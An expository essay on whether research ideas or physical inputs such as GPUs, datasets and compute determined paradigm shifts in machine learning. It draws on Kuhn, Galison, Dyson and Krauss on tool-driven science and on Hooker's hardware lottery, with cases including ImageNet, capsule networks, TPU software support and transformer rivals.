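# Hardware, data and compute as gatekeepers of paradigm change in machine learning

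## What are a paradigm, an idea and a physical input in machine learning?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples or trial and error instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. Researchers have changed their dominant approach several times since the 1950s. Each change needed both research ideas, such as a better way to adjust a neural network, and physical inputs: chips, computing time, datasets, and in some cases simulators or robots. People disagree about whether ideas or physical inputs determined when each change happened, and about which of them determined the approach that became dominant. Most of the dispute concerns neural networks.

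### Training a neural network

A neural network applies a long chain of simple arithmetic to input numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function. One popular function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The last layer's numbers are the output, perhaps one score for each kind of object the photograph might show. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) write that a typical system of the time might have hundreds of millions of weights.

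Training starts from the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. For example, a network with a single weight w might turn an input x into the output wx. With w = 3 and x = 2, the output is 6. If the right answer is 10 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 8. The derivative of the loss with respect to w is (6 − 10) × 2 = −8, so the loss falls as w rises. The training program therefore moves w a small step in the direction opposite to the derivative. With a step size of 0.1, w rises by 0.1 × 8 to 3.8, the output becomes 7.6 and the loss falls to 2.88. Further steps bring the output close to 10.

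A real network has millions of weights, and most of them affect the output only through later layers. One could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to see how the loss changes, but with 200 million weights, a single step would take 200 million runs. Backpropagation, described in *Learning Representations by Back-Propagating Errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986), avoids these repeated runs. It starts at the output and works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus to calculate the derivative for each layer as the derivative for the layer above it times a local factor. One backward sweep yields the derivative for every weight. In practice, the program does this for a small batch of examples, averages the derivatives, takes a step and goes on to the next batch, until the average loss stops falling.

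### Matrix products, chips and FLOP

Nearly all of this arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A layer with P inputs and M outputs has a P-by-M table of weights, and passing N examples through it means multiplying an N-by-P table of inputs by the table of weights. Each of the N × M results takes P multiplications and about as many additions, so the product takes about 2NPM operations. The backward sweep involves two more products of the same size, one for the derivatives of the weights and one for the derivatives passed to the layer below. The total is about 6NPM operations, or six per weight for each example, because the layer has PM weights. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the corresponding rule of thumb that training a transformer, the network design behind current language models, takes about six operations per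 weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text.

The unit for these operations is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) defines it as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts. FLOP measure the size of a job, and FLOP per second measure the speed of a chip. *Estimation*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calculates the count for the original transformer of 2017. Passing one token forward takes 3.1 × 10^8 FLOP, including the backward sweep triples that, and the training run covered 7.5 billion tokens, for a total of about 7 × 10^18 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives 9.6 × 10^18 with all 213 million weights, which is too high because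 about 60 million of them are in look-up tables that involve no multiplication. The EU AI Act, as Epoch AI notes, also uses the unit, setting a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks".

A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of an ordinary computer, suits this work poorly. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to programming its chips, a CPU runs a few tens of instruction sequences at once, each as fast as possible, and uses more of its transistors for caching data and controlling the flow of the program. A graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for 3D graphics, runs thousands of sequences at once, each more slowly, and uses more of its transistors for arithmetic. The entries of a matrix product don't depend on one another, so thousands of sequences can compute them side by side. Doubling the sides of two square matrices also multiplies the arithmetic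 by eight but the data to fetch from memory only by four, so large products keep a chip busy with arithmetic. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, this is a large part of why researchers use designs that consist mostly of matrix multiplication.

Chip makers have since added units dedicated to matrix multiplication. According to *How to Think About GPUs*, NVIDIA's H100 reaches 990 trillion FLOP per second in its matrix units, fifteen times the 66 trillion in its general-purpose cores. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) measured how such specialisation affects running times on an older GPU. In one layer of the language model BERT, matrix products made up 99.80% of the FLOP but only 61% of the time. Normalisation steps made up 0.17% of the FLOP but took 25.5% of the time, because moving data to and from memory is slow. A FLOP count is therefore a poor guide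 to how long an unconventional method takes to run on a given chip. A method that does not break down into matrix products may start with a speed disadvantage of ten times or more. This is one cause of the "hardware lottery", Sara Hooker's term for an idea winning because it suits the available hardware and software.

### Labelled data, and where ideas end

A labelled dataset is a collection of examples with the right answer attached to each, such as photographs labelled "house" or "car". The program uses the label as the target when it computes the loss. Researchers also hold back some examples as a test set, to check whether the trained network gives sensible answers on inputs that were not used in training. A public test set also lets anyone compare rival methods on equal terms. Labelling takes human labour. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025) recounts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*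 that, for ImageNet, Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford gathered pictures from the web, classified them with the help of a database of English words and hired gig workers to label them, in a project that ran from 2006 to 2009.

An idea, by contrast, is something a paper can pass on in full, such as backpropagation or the ReLU. The distinction is not always clear. ImageNet was an input to everyone who trained a network on it, but Li started it against conventional wisdom, and her judgement about what the field lacked was surely an idea. Software is harder to classify. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton name GPUs and large datasets as key enablers of deep learning and add that open-source libraries, which compute derivatives automatically, greatly enhanced them. Such a library is a set of ideas, implemented so that other people don't have to do the work themselves.

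### Paradigms and the candidate changes

A paradigm is the set of methods, model problems and standards that a research field shares at a given time. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In his account, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), a few concrete solved problems become the models of good research. Training a deep network on labelled photographs and reporting its error on the ImageNet test set is an example, because it has a method, a model problem and a standard. Kuhn's concept fits machine learning only loosely. Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020) compares paradigms with model-types, which are families of methods such as neural networks or decision trees. Commitment to a model-type shapes which problems researchers choose and narrows their search for solutions, much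 as a paradigm does in Kuhn's account, but a model-type is not a theory and contains no hypotheses about the world.

Four changes in machine learning are candidates for the name.

- From symbolic AI to statistical learning. Symbolic programs applied hand-designed rules of inference to hand-designed statements of knowledge; statistical methods fit their rules to data.
- From hand-designed features to deep learning. Engineers used to write the code that turned raw pixels or sound into useful measurements, and only a simple classifier on top learned from data. In a deep network every layer learns, or nearly every one.
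- From task-specific training to pre-trained language models. Developers stopped training a fresh system on labelled examples for each task, and began to train one large network to predict missing words in great quantities of text and then adapt it.
- From imitation of text to reinforcement learning on tasks. A pre-trained model reproduces patterns in what people have written; in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward.

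The later changes kept much of what came before. Deep learning is a statistical method, language models are deep networks, and reinforcement learning on tasks usually starts from a pre-trained model. The scarce input changed more sharply. Bengio and colleagues point out that a label that picks one of N categories carries at most log2(N) bits of information, or about ten bits for a thousand categories. A reward also carries only a few bits. Predicting missing words needs no labels, only text and a great deal of compute (the amount of calculation available or used). Reinforcement learning needs a very large number of attempts, so it needs environments, which are simulated or real settings where the system can act and receive feedback.

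### Three ways a missing input can hold back an idea

Sometimes nobody can run an idea, in the sense that running it would take more time or money than anyone will spend. Any computer can carry out any training procedure if given enough time and memory. One H100 at 40% of its peak speed (large training runs typically reach 30 to 50%, according to Epoch AI) would complete the 2017 transformer's training in about five hours. The same chip would need about 40,000 years for the largest training run known to Epoch AI in mid-2026, that of the language model Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Inputs other than compute can also be missing. A method that learns from a robot's own attempts needs a robot, or a simulator good enough to replace it.

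Other ideas can be run but show no advantage at a scale researchers can afford. Dotan and Milli draw two curves, one for a method that does better with little data and one for a method that does better with a lot. As an invented example, suppose method A's error falls with the number of examples D as D^−0.1, and method B's as 4 × D^−0.2. B overtakes A only when D passes 4^10, about a million. With ten thousand examples B's error is nearly 60% higher than A's, and with ten million it is 20% lower. A sensible researcher with ten thousand examples would pick A. To choose B, the researcher would have to measure how steeply each curve falls or believe that more data will help. According to Hsu, Ilya Sutskever believed this about neural networks when he was a graduate student in Toronto.

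More data can also remove an idea's advantage. Around 2006, researchers revived interest in deep networks by first training the layers without labels, which is called unsupervised pre-training. LeCun and colleagues write that this step turned out to be necessary only for small datasets. Pre-training later came back, and Bengio and colleagues credit it with making very large language models possible, since unlabelled text is plentiful. How good the idea looked depended on how much labelled and unlabelled data researchers had.

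An idea can also run and beat its rivals yet change few minds, because the field has no shared test that it takes seriously. In 2011 DanNet, a neural network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, won four image-recognition contests. Hsu writes that these wins could not change the field of computer vision because the datasets were small, whereas a win on ImageNet the next year did. His reading is plausible, though the case may belong partly under the previous heading, since a network's lead over its rivals may have been smaller on small datasets as well as less persuasive. Dotan and Milli argue that ImageNet led researchers to adopt deep learning and, at the same time, to judge methods where data and compute are abundant, the conditions in which deep learning does best. If they are right, a shared dataset can influence which method wins as well as show which one performs better.

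The three cases leave different evidence in the record. If nobody could run an idea, there will be proposals and perhaps toy demonstrations, but no results at the scale that matters. If the idea's advantage was hidden, there will be published comparisons in which it did no better than its rivals. If only a convincing test was missing, there will be wins that the field ignored. The remedies also differ, since a good shared test may cost far less than a thousandfold increase in compute.

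### Why "ideas or inputs?" is the wrong question

Hsu writes of deep networks, big datasets and GPU computing that "each of these needed the other". If so, credit for the 2012 result cannot be divided among them in percentages, because the result required all three and each has an equal claim to the whole of it. In the same way, a field's area cannot be divided into a share from its length and a share from its width. But one field may be larger than another only because it is wider, and a difference between two machine learning results may likewise be due to just one of the three factors.

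One narrower, more useful question is which ingredient arrived last. For the deep-learning breakthrough, backpropagation was in print by 1986, while NVIDIA introduced its system for general computing on GPUs in 2006 and ImageNet was complete in 2009. By these dates, the inputs came last. But Bengio and colleagues also count the discovery that ReLUs make deep networks easy to train among the advances behind the 2012 result, and that idea came long after 1986. The answer therefore depends on whether "the idea" means backpropagation alone or includes later discoveries such as this one.

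The evidence is better when either the idea or the physical input varied while the other stayed the same, as when the same network is trained on ten times the data, or a dozen methods are tested on the same data and chips. Experimenters can arrange this, but it seldom happens outside experiments, because successful ideas attract more of the inputs they use. Once many researchers had committed to deep learning, as Dotan and Milli describe, companies wrote software for it and designed chips around its calculations. Ideas and inputs therefore grew together, and each now looks like the cause of the other.

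It is hardest to say what would have happened otherwise, but duplicate discoveries help. Several groups found backpropagation independently during the 1970s and 1980s, according to LeCun and colleagues, so losing any one of their papers would probably have changed little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more sceptical about assigning causes in general, because a revolution may start from quite ordinary work with unexpectedly large effects. This is a fair warning about triggers, but it has less force against claims about preconditions because, according to the same entry, a field must be in a state where such work can act as a trigger.

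A mistaken belief can persist because researchers lack a physical input. In the late 1990s most machine-learning researchers had given up on neural networks, partly because they expected gradient descent to get stuck at poor settings of the weights that no small change would improve. LeCun and colleagues report that this is rarely a problem with large networks. Researchers who could train only small networks had little chance to discover this.

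## Are scientific revolutions driven by tools or by ideas?

Historians and philosophers of science have debated a similar question for decades, mostly with examples from physics, chemistry and biology. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) is the best-known account that favors ideas. Peter Galison's *Image and Logic* (1997) is usually cited in favor of tools, although Galison's own position is more complicated.

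### Kuhn's crises and Galison's detectors

In Kuhn's account, researchers in a mature science spend most of their time on what he calls normal science. They share a paradigm and extend it to more and more problems, confident that it can solve each one. This detailed work inevitably turns up anomalies, results that the paradigm should explain but doesn't. Every paradigm always has some, so a single anomaly causes little alarm. But if the best researchers keep failing to resolve them, the community loses confidence in the paradigm, and in the crisis that follows it considers serious alternatives. A revolution happens when one alternative draws a leading group of researchers away from the old paradigm.

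New instruments play only a small part in this sequence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kuhn thought that a typical revolution reorganises familiar material, as relativity did, without a large stock of new results. He also thought that a revolution changes the standards by which researchers judge one another's work, so experiments and logic alone cannot settle the dispute. The new paradigm rarely solves every problem that the old one seemed to solve, an effect now called "Kuhn loss". Almost no scholars of science accept the model in every detail today. The theory gives ideas the main role but leaves a gap about their origin, since Kuhn admitted that he did not know how scientists in a crisis come up with them.

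Galison, a historian of physics, tells the history of twentieth-century particle physics through its detectors and follows two traditions. In the image tradition, physicists built devices that make particle tracks visible, such as the cloud chamber, and a single clear photograph could persuade them that a new particle existed. In the logic tradition, they wired electronic counters together and argued from the statistics of many counts. Each tradition had its own skills and standards of evidence, which physicists carried from one generation of machines to the next. From the 1970s, they merged the two traditions in electronic detectors that also produce images.

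Galison disagrees with Kuhn largely about timing. In Galison's history, theory, experiment and instruments each change abruptly, but seldom at the same time. A physicist who gives up a theory can go on using the same detector, and this continuity holds the field together. Similarly, machine learning researchers kept backpropagation and GPUs when they moved from labelled photographs to unlabelled text.

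### Dyson's count

In *Imagined Worlds* (1997), the physicist Freeman Dyson complained that Kuhn had misled a generation of students into believing that all revolutions start from concepts. Dyson counted seven concept-driven revolutions in the last 500 years and about twenty tool-driven ones. The concept-driven revolutions were quantum mechanics, which he thought Kuhn had used as his model, and six others associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. His two main examples of tool-driven revolutions were Galileo's use of the telescope and Crick and Watson's use of X-ray diffraction, a technique for working out the structure of molecules. In a passage that opens *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century*, he writes that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven one discovers "new things that have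 to be explained".

The numbers depend heavily on what counts as a revolution. One of the historian I. B. Cohen's criteria was that people at the time saw a revolution happening. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Copernicus fails this test because few people paid attention to his work for half a century.

Some cases are also hard to classify as driven by tools or by ideas. *Microwaves, magnetism and machine grease* (Jogalekar, 2010) recounts how William and Lawrence Bragg learned to locate the atoms in a crystal from the wavelength of X-rays and the angles at which they scatter. Without that technique there would have been no X-ray images of DNA. But such an image is a pattern of spots, and somebody still had to think of a double helix that would produce it. The idea came after the tool, so if the test is what arrived last, the case supports Dyson only if one counts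 the images and ignores the model.

Dyson later took a milder view. Mein Naturwissenschaftsblog's *Kuhn and Galison* (2019) quotes him as writing that "both pictures are true and neither is complete", and that Kuhn and Galison differ mainly in emphasis. By 2012 he was describing concept-driven and tool-driven phases that alternate and build on each other, according to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*. The two accounts can also be combined in sequence. As the Association for Psychological Science's *Innovative methods* observes, a new method sometimes produces data that do not fit the existing paradigm, and such data start the crisis in Kuhn's account.

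In Edge's *Einstein and Poincare*, Galison speaks of moments when scientists flip "back and forth between abstraction and concreteness", so he did not hold that machines simply produce ideas either. His example is relativity, which Kuhn's supporters cite as pure reorganisation. Galison connects it with a practical problem that surrounded Einstein in Bern, how to synchronise distant railway clocks. Historians of physics were divided. Physics World's *Railways and the roots of relativity* reports that one of them privately called Galison's book on the subject "a travesty", a verdict the reviewer thought unfair. The clocks show that Einstein had the problem in front of him, but it is much harder to establish from a single case whether he needed it to develop relativity.

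### Krauss's 761 discoveries

Alexander Krauss has tried to replace single cases with counts. In *Redefining the scientific method*, Krauss (2024) collected all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in science from 1901 to 2022, and another 228 from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. For each discovery, he checked whether the work in the main publication involved observation, an experiment, a hypothesis test, and a "sophisticated" method or instrument, meaning one that extends people's mental or sensory abilities and that others can use. Of the 761 discoveries, 94% involved observation, 81% a hypothesis test and 75% an experiment. Every Nobel discovery used a sophisticated method or instrument.

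Krauss's later paper, *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (2025), extends the claim from discoveries to whole fields. He traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that each emerged through a new method or tool. In about a quarter of cases, such as laser physics and X-ray crystallography, the field is the tool. He concludes that how fast scientists make tools largely determines how fast new fields open.

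Krauss also challenges Kuhn directly in *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, with evidence that science accumulates. He argues that if revolutions regularly overturned earlier work, the record should contain many abandoned discoveries. But he finds that scientists have abandoned only about 1% of more than 750 major discoveries, and that no major method or field has disappeared completely.

### What the counts can and cannot settle

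All 761 discoveries in Krauss's Nobel sample used a sophisticated method, because Einstein's mathematics counts as a method just as an astronomer's telescope does. The probability of finding such a method is therefore 1 whether a discovery was driven by tools or by ideas, so finding one is not evidence for either.

There is some better evidence, from the timing of discoveries. *Predictable serendipity* (2026), which also examines over 750 major discoveries, finds that those with a reported lucky moment, about one in six, came soon after the creation of a new tool, and that other researchers with the same tool could have made them. We would expect this if the tool was the last thing needed for the discovery. The discovery of X-rays with a discharge tube fits this pattern very well. The finding is weaker evidence about the other five in six, where somebody may have had to think of the right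 question first.

A second difficulty is that Krauss uses the word "method" broadly. About 6% of his discoveries involved neither observation nor experiment, including the Nash equilibrium, a concept from game theory, and Feynman diagrams, a way of organising calculations in physics. He counts these as discoveries made with a method, but most people would call them ideas, since a paper can convey them in full. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) uses a narrower definition that excludes theoretical frameworks, and classes 149 of the 533 Nobel discoveries as methods or tools in their own right. This is an improvement, although his list of methods still includes calculus and statistical inference.

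In the same paper, Krauss looked at how inventors created ten of the tools behind the most Nobel discoveries, including the electron microscope, the particle accelerator and PCR, a procedure for copying DNA. Most of the ten cost less than $1,000 to develop in 2025 prices. Kary Mullis needed little more for PCR than a test tube, a few reagents and a source of heat. Ernest Lawrence's first working accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. Ronald Fisher developed modern statistics, also among the ten, with a cheap calculator. Typically the inventor had run into the limits of an older tool and thought of a way round them.

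A revolution can be tool-driven in Krauss's sense even if the scarce ingredient was the idea for the tool. His evidence therefore gives little support to the view that scientific progress depends on expensive physical inputs. This argument has limits, because researchers seldom do their research with the first prototype. Lawrence's later, larger accelerators cost about a hundred times as much as his first. Arne Tiselius developed electrophoresis, a way of separating proteins, with the help of an ultracentrifuge that his supervisor had already built.

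All of these samples leave out failures. They omit the laboratories that bought a new instrument and found nothing of note, so nobody can tell from them how much a new instrument raises the chance of a discovery. This makes tools look more powerful than they are. But the samples also omit good ideas that nobody had the equipment to test, which makes tools look less powerful, so the net bias could go either way.

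The bias is easier to predict for the claim that science is cumulative. Prize committees and compilers of "greatest discoveries" lists pick work that has held up, so a theory that chemists once celebrated and later dropped had little chance of entering the sample, and a low rate of abandonment is almost guaranteed. Kuhn also never predicted that chemists would give up chemistry or throw away their instruments. Galison described how methods survive while theories change.

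Reviewers have been kinder to the case for tools, which Krauss (2026) sets out at book length in *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*. *Why AI systems are most useful as designers of new scientific tools* (Nature, 2026) concludes from it that helping to design instruments might be AI's most important contribution to science. That conclusion doesn't depend on the stronger historical thesis that tools drive scientific revolutions. More designers would help if what held back most great tools was a shortage of good designs.

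### Is a GPU a telescope or a cheaper workshop?

Dyson's contrast suggests asking whether a physical input to machine learning supplies facts that nobody expected, as Galileo's telescope did, or only lets people carry out plans they already had, as a cheaper workshop would. Galileo could not have found the moons of Jupiter by thinking harder, and nobody had a plan to find them.

A GPU only speeds up arithmetic that a CPU can also do, but it can serve as a workshop when researchers have predicted what they will find with it, or as a telescope when they have not. The team that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012 wrote that its results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available", a sentence quoted by Dotan and Milli. For that team, the next generation of chips was a workshop. Fast chips worked as a telescope when researchers discovered that large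 networks seldom get stuck at poor settings of their weights, because most had expected the opposite.

A dataset can serve as training material or as a test. As training material, more photographs let a known method learn more. As a test, a dataset is a measuring instrument whose resolution depends on its size. If a method's true error rate is p, the random error in measuring it on n images is about √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 20%, that is two percentage points for 400 images and 0.2 points for 40,000. The larger test can therefore clearly separate two methods whose error rates differ by one point, which the smaller test can't do reliably.

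In Dotan and Milli's comparison of the 2010 editions, ImageNet had 1,461,406 images in 1,000 classes, while PASCAL VOC, the better-established contest, had 19,737 images in 20. Jia Deng, who led the paper that introduced ImageNet, remembered critics asking why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet handle one. What deep networks later did with the data was news to those critics, but Ilya Sutskever already expected neural networks to improve with more data, so for him it was closer to a plan that had become feasible.

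Large networks probably produce surprises more often than this strict test suggests. The chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar argues in Scientific American that chemistry relies on tools more than physics does because chemical systems are too complex to derive from first principles. Machine learning is in much the same position, since nobody can work out on paper how well a large network will do at a new kind of task. Researchers have to train one and test it.

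### When the standard changes along with the method

Telescope observations can settle a dispute only if both sides accept them. Dotan and Milli doubt that comparisons between families of methods in machine learning are that neutral. They argue that a researcher committed to deep learning also has views about which problems matter and what resources a method may reasonably use. When a network does badly, that researcher can blame a shortage of data or compute and ask for more. A researcher committed to a method that works with little data would judge the same failure differently. Dotan and Milli call this a methodological version of Kuhn's incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between paradigms. They leave out his more controversial claims, that the two sides mean different things by the same words and in some sense live in different worlds. The two camps in machine learning understand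 each other well enough but disagree about how to judge the results.

After 2012, researchers usually judged a method by its accuracy, regardless of how much data or compute it used. OpenAI's figures, which Dotan and Milli reproduce, show the compute behind leading results doubling about every two years before 2012 and every three to four months afterwards. Judging methods by accuracy alone suits deep learning and favours whoever can pay for the compute. Dotan and Milli cite a 2019 warning by Strubell and colleagues that researchers without large-scale compute would be unable to carry out their good ideas. Researchers who cared more about energy use or privacy might have ranked methods by their accuracy for a given amount of energy or personal data.

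How far this weakens the case for deep learning depends on the period. No deep network entered the ImageNet challenge in 2010 or 2011, so supporters of other methods competed only with each other. In 2012 they lost to one on a test they had chosen to enter, which does not look much like incommensurability. The argument is stronger for later years. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks, and researchers in other areas took success at classifying photographs as a sign that the approach would work for them too.

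They were extrapolating, and at first there was something like a Kuhn loss. As late as 2020, Dotan and Milli wrote that older families of methods were often better at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning. Researchers' commitment to deep networks led them to overlook such weaknesses, but it also gave them a reason to work on them, and Dotan and Milli list several attempts to build these abilities into deep networks.

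## What does the hardware lottery thesis claim, and does it hold?

A field's tools, like its standards, can favour one method before anyone has compared it fairly with its rivals. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, argues that hardware and software have often determined which ideas in computer science succeeded. In her sense, an idea wins the lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available tools, not because it is superior to the alternatives. Researchers can check whether an idea suits the tools by measuring how fast it runs on them. To show that it was not superior, they would have to know how its rivals would have done on machines that suited them, which Hooker admits is hard to model.

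### Separate tribes and lost decades

Engineers built the first computers for single tasks, so a new program often meant a new machine. That changed as the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a trend called Moore's law. General-purpose processors improved so quickly that they soon overtook specialised ones, and chip makers had little reason to risk unusual designs. Machine learning researchers had no influence on chip design. According to Hooker, they reasonably began to treat hardware as fixed and work around it, and the people who worked on chips, software and algorithms became "separate tribes".

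Hooker's main example of the damage is the "lost decades" of neural networks. She dates the first version of backpropagation to 1963 and its use in deep image-recognition networks to 1989, but the field widely accepted deep networks only much later. She attributes much of the delay to CPUs. A CPU gets its data through a single channel from memory, and the matrix products of a deep network quickly fill that channel. A series of essays from the early 1980s argued that neural networks would need massively parallel machines, and a few groups built special chips for them in the 1990s, but there were too few buyers to sustain these projects. The parallel chip that eventually succeeded, the GPU, had been designed for graphics, which is why Hooker calls the breakthrough a "hardware fluke".

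Symbolic AI had better software tools than neural networks did. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to master LISP or Prolog, programming languages that handle logical expressions well. Neural network researchers had no obviously suitable language before Matlab added support for neural networks in 1992, and most wrote their programs in low-level languages such as C++. Hooker calls this a software lottery. She thinks symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted easily with the languages and machines of the time.

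This history supports a weaker conclusion than Hooker's. She writes that most of the special-purpose AI machines completed in the 1980s and early 1990s, such as the Connection Machine, favoured logic programming. Symbolic AI therefore had suitable languages and, for a time, dedicated hardware, but it still lost its lead. Good tools may have prolonged its popularity, but they didn't make it work. Neural networks lacked large labelled datasets as well as fast chips, so a lack of hardware doesn't fully explain their delay.

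Software lotteries seem to have become more common since. Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023). Many remembered writing their own code for each project, whereas now nearly everyone uses the same few libraries. One said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". After BERT was released in 2018, researchers began to share trained models as well as code. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT. Not all of these papers used it, but only two other papers had ever been cited by more than 20% of the archive's papers in a single year. Even the interviewees who most disliked Python used it for most of their work, because it had the toolkits they needed.

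Gururaja and colleagues compare a winning tool to a grant, because it lets a group attempt projects it otherwise could not. It also makes work that the tool doesn't support harder by comparison. Their interviewees also saw benefits, such as new students becoming productive in weeks instead of six months. Nearly all the interviewees had successful careers at Western institutions, so the sample would probably miss anyone who left the field because the tools didn't support an unusual idea.

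### Work per byte

Whether an idea suits a GPU usually depends on how much arithmetic it involves for each byte the chip moves to or from memory. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices of 4-byte numbers takes about 2n³ operations, counted the same way as for a neural network layer. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which is 3n² numbers or 12n² bytes. That gives 2n³ / 12n² = n/6 operations per byte, which is 10 for n = 60 and 1,000 for n = 6,000. The ratio grows with n because each number is used in n multiplications, and a well-written program keeps it in fast memory on the chip while it is needed.

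Adding two vectors of n numbers takes n operations. The chip reads 2n numbers and writes n, which is 12n bytes at four bytes per number, so it does one twelfth of an operation per byte. This ratio is the same for longer vectors because the chip uses each number only once.

*Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li et al., 2026), a paper on an alternative to the transformer, gives a figure of about 295 operations per byte for matrix multiplication on NVIDIA's H100. With much less work per byte, the arithmetic units stand idle while data arrive. The figure applies to 2-byte numbers, which halve the traffic compared with 4-byte numbers. Multiplying two n × n matrices then involves n/3 operations per byte, which reaches 295 when n is a little under 900. Adding two vectors involves only one sixth of an operation per byte, so it uses less than 0.1% of the chip's peak speed, and doubling the number of arithmetic units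 would not make it any faster.

### Capsule networks and software that does not travel

Paul Barham and Michael Isard ran into this kind of problem with capsule networks, a 2017 image recognition design intended to handle rotated objects and the way parts make up a whole better than standard image networks do. In *Machine Learning Systems Are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), they report that the new operations ran reasonably well on a CPU but caused trouble on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

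Much of the trouble came from kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation on a chip. Engineers tune a few important kernels by hand and leave the rest to automatic compilers. Barham and Isard tested such compilers on an ordinary convolution, the basic operation of image networks, and one hour-long search produced a kernel that was eight times too slow. In another test, a compiler beat a hand-tuned kernel after about 17 minutes, but a full program needs many kernels. The fastest way to run capsules was to build them from operations that the standard libraries already supported. This meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary, which further slows a chip that already can't get data fast enough.

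Barham and Isard conclude that engineers are doing excellent work on five-year-old benchmarks but gradually making it harder to explore new ideas. Nair and Jiang (2018) recovered some of the lost speed in a Princeton student project, *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, which used custom kernels to make training 2.2 times faster. These measurements all concern speed, so they don't show whether capsule networks would have recognised images better than standard networks if engineers had spent as many years tuning them.

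In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Dinh and colleagues, including Hooker, looked at the problem more broadly. They took about 65 functions from each of three popular libraries, PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, combining the most used functions with a random sample of others. They then ran the libraries' own tests on a GPU and a TPU. On the TPU, 44% of the PyTorch functions failed at least some of their tests, compared with 8% on the GPU. Of those that ran on both, 81.4% were more than ten times slower on the TPU. One sorting function took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and almost a second on the TPU. The TPU failure rate was similar, at 46%, among the twenty most used PyTorch functions.

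JAX did far better on the same TPU. Only 3% of its functions failed, and 91.8% ran faster on it than on the GPU. Google developed JAX with TPUs in mind, while PyTorch's developers added TPU support later through a separate library. Because the chip was the same, most of PyTorch's losses probably came from software. The study is better evidence for a software lottery than for a hardware lottery in the narrow sense.

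The slowdowns also look worse than they would in practice. Mince and colleagues timed simple functions that finish quickly, so fixed overhead such as compiling and moving data takes up a larger share of the time than in a training run that lasts weeks. The chips and library versions were not new even in 2023, so these numbers are a poor guide to the slowdown today.

### Did the transformer's rivals lose on quality or on speed?

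Attention, the central operation of a transformer, compares each token of a text with all the earlier ones. These comparisons are matrix products, which suit a GPU, but their number grows with the square of the text's length. The older recurrent neural networks process a text in order and update a fixed-size summary, called the state, at each token. Their computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, but each update depends on the previous state, so a GPU cannot process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

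Recurrent networks seem to have lost to transformers mainly because they were slower to train. Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *ParaRNN*, trained them in parallel. They treated the updates for a text of L tokens as L equations, guessed all the states at once, and improved the guesses with Newton's method. Each round of the method solves a linear approximation of the equations, which takes about log₂ L parallel steps, or 11 for a text of 2,048 tokens, and three rounds were enough. Training ran up to 665 times faster than with a simple step-by-step program. Recurrent networks with 7 billion weights trained this way predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

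This result supports half of Hooker's thesis. Recurrent networks had fallen behind for a reason that had little to do with how well they can predict text. But once that obstacle was removed, they only matched transformers, so the result gives no sign that the better idea lost. Danieli and colleagues also had to simplify the connections inside the networks to make the computation manageable, so they did not test quite the same designs that researchers had abandoned. Their remedy was a mathematical idea that runs on ordinary GPUs, so it did not require new hardware.

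State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, avoid the problem by keeping the update linear. In a simple version, the new state is h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + b_t x_t, where x_t is the current input and a_t controls how quickly the previous state decays. Linear updates are easy to combine in parallel but less expressive. Danieli and colleagues write that designers accepted this restriction out of necessity. Mamba-2 gave up some additional expressive power so that training could use the GPU's matrix units.

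These models have a mixed record on quality. Lahoti and colleagues trained several designs with 1.5 billion weights on the same 100 billion tokens. Their best Mamba-3 model averaged 57.6% on a set of standard language tests, against 55.4% for a transformer. But on a test of extracting information from semi-structured text, the transformer scored 48.9 and the basic Mamba-3 model 28.5. Mamba's fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a text, whereas attention lets a transformer use any earlier part of it directly. Using one attention layer for every five Mamba layers raised the score to 58.5.

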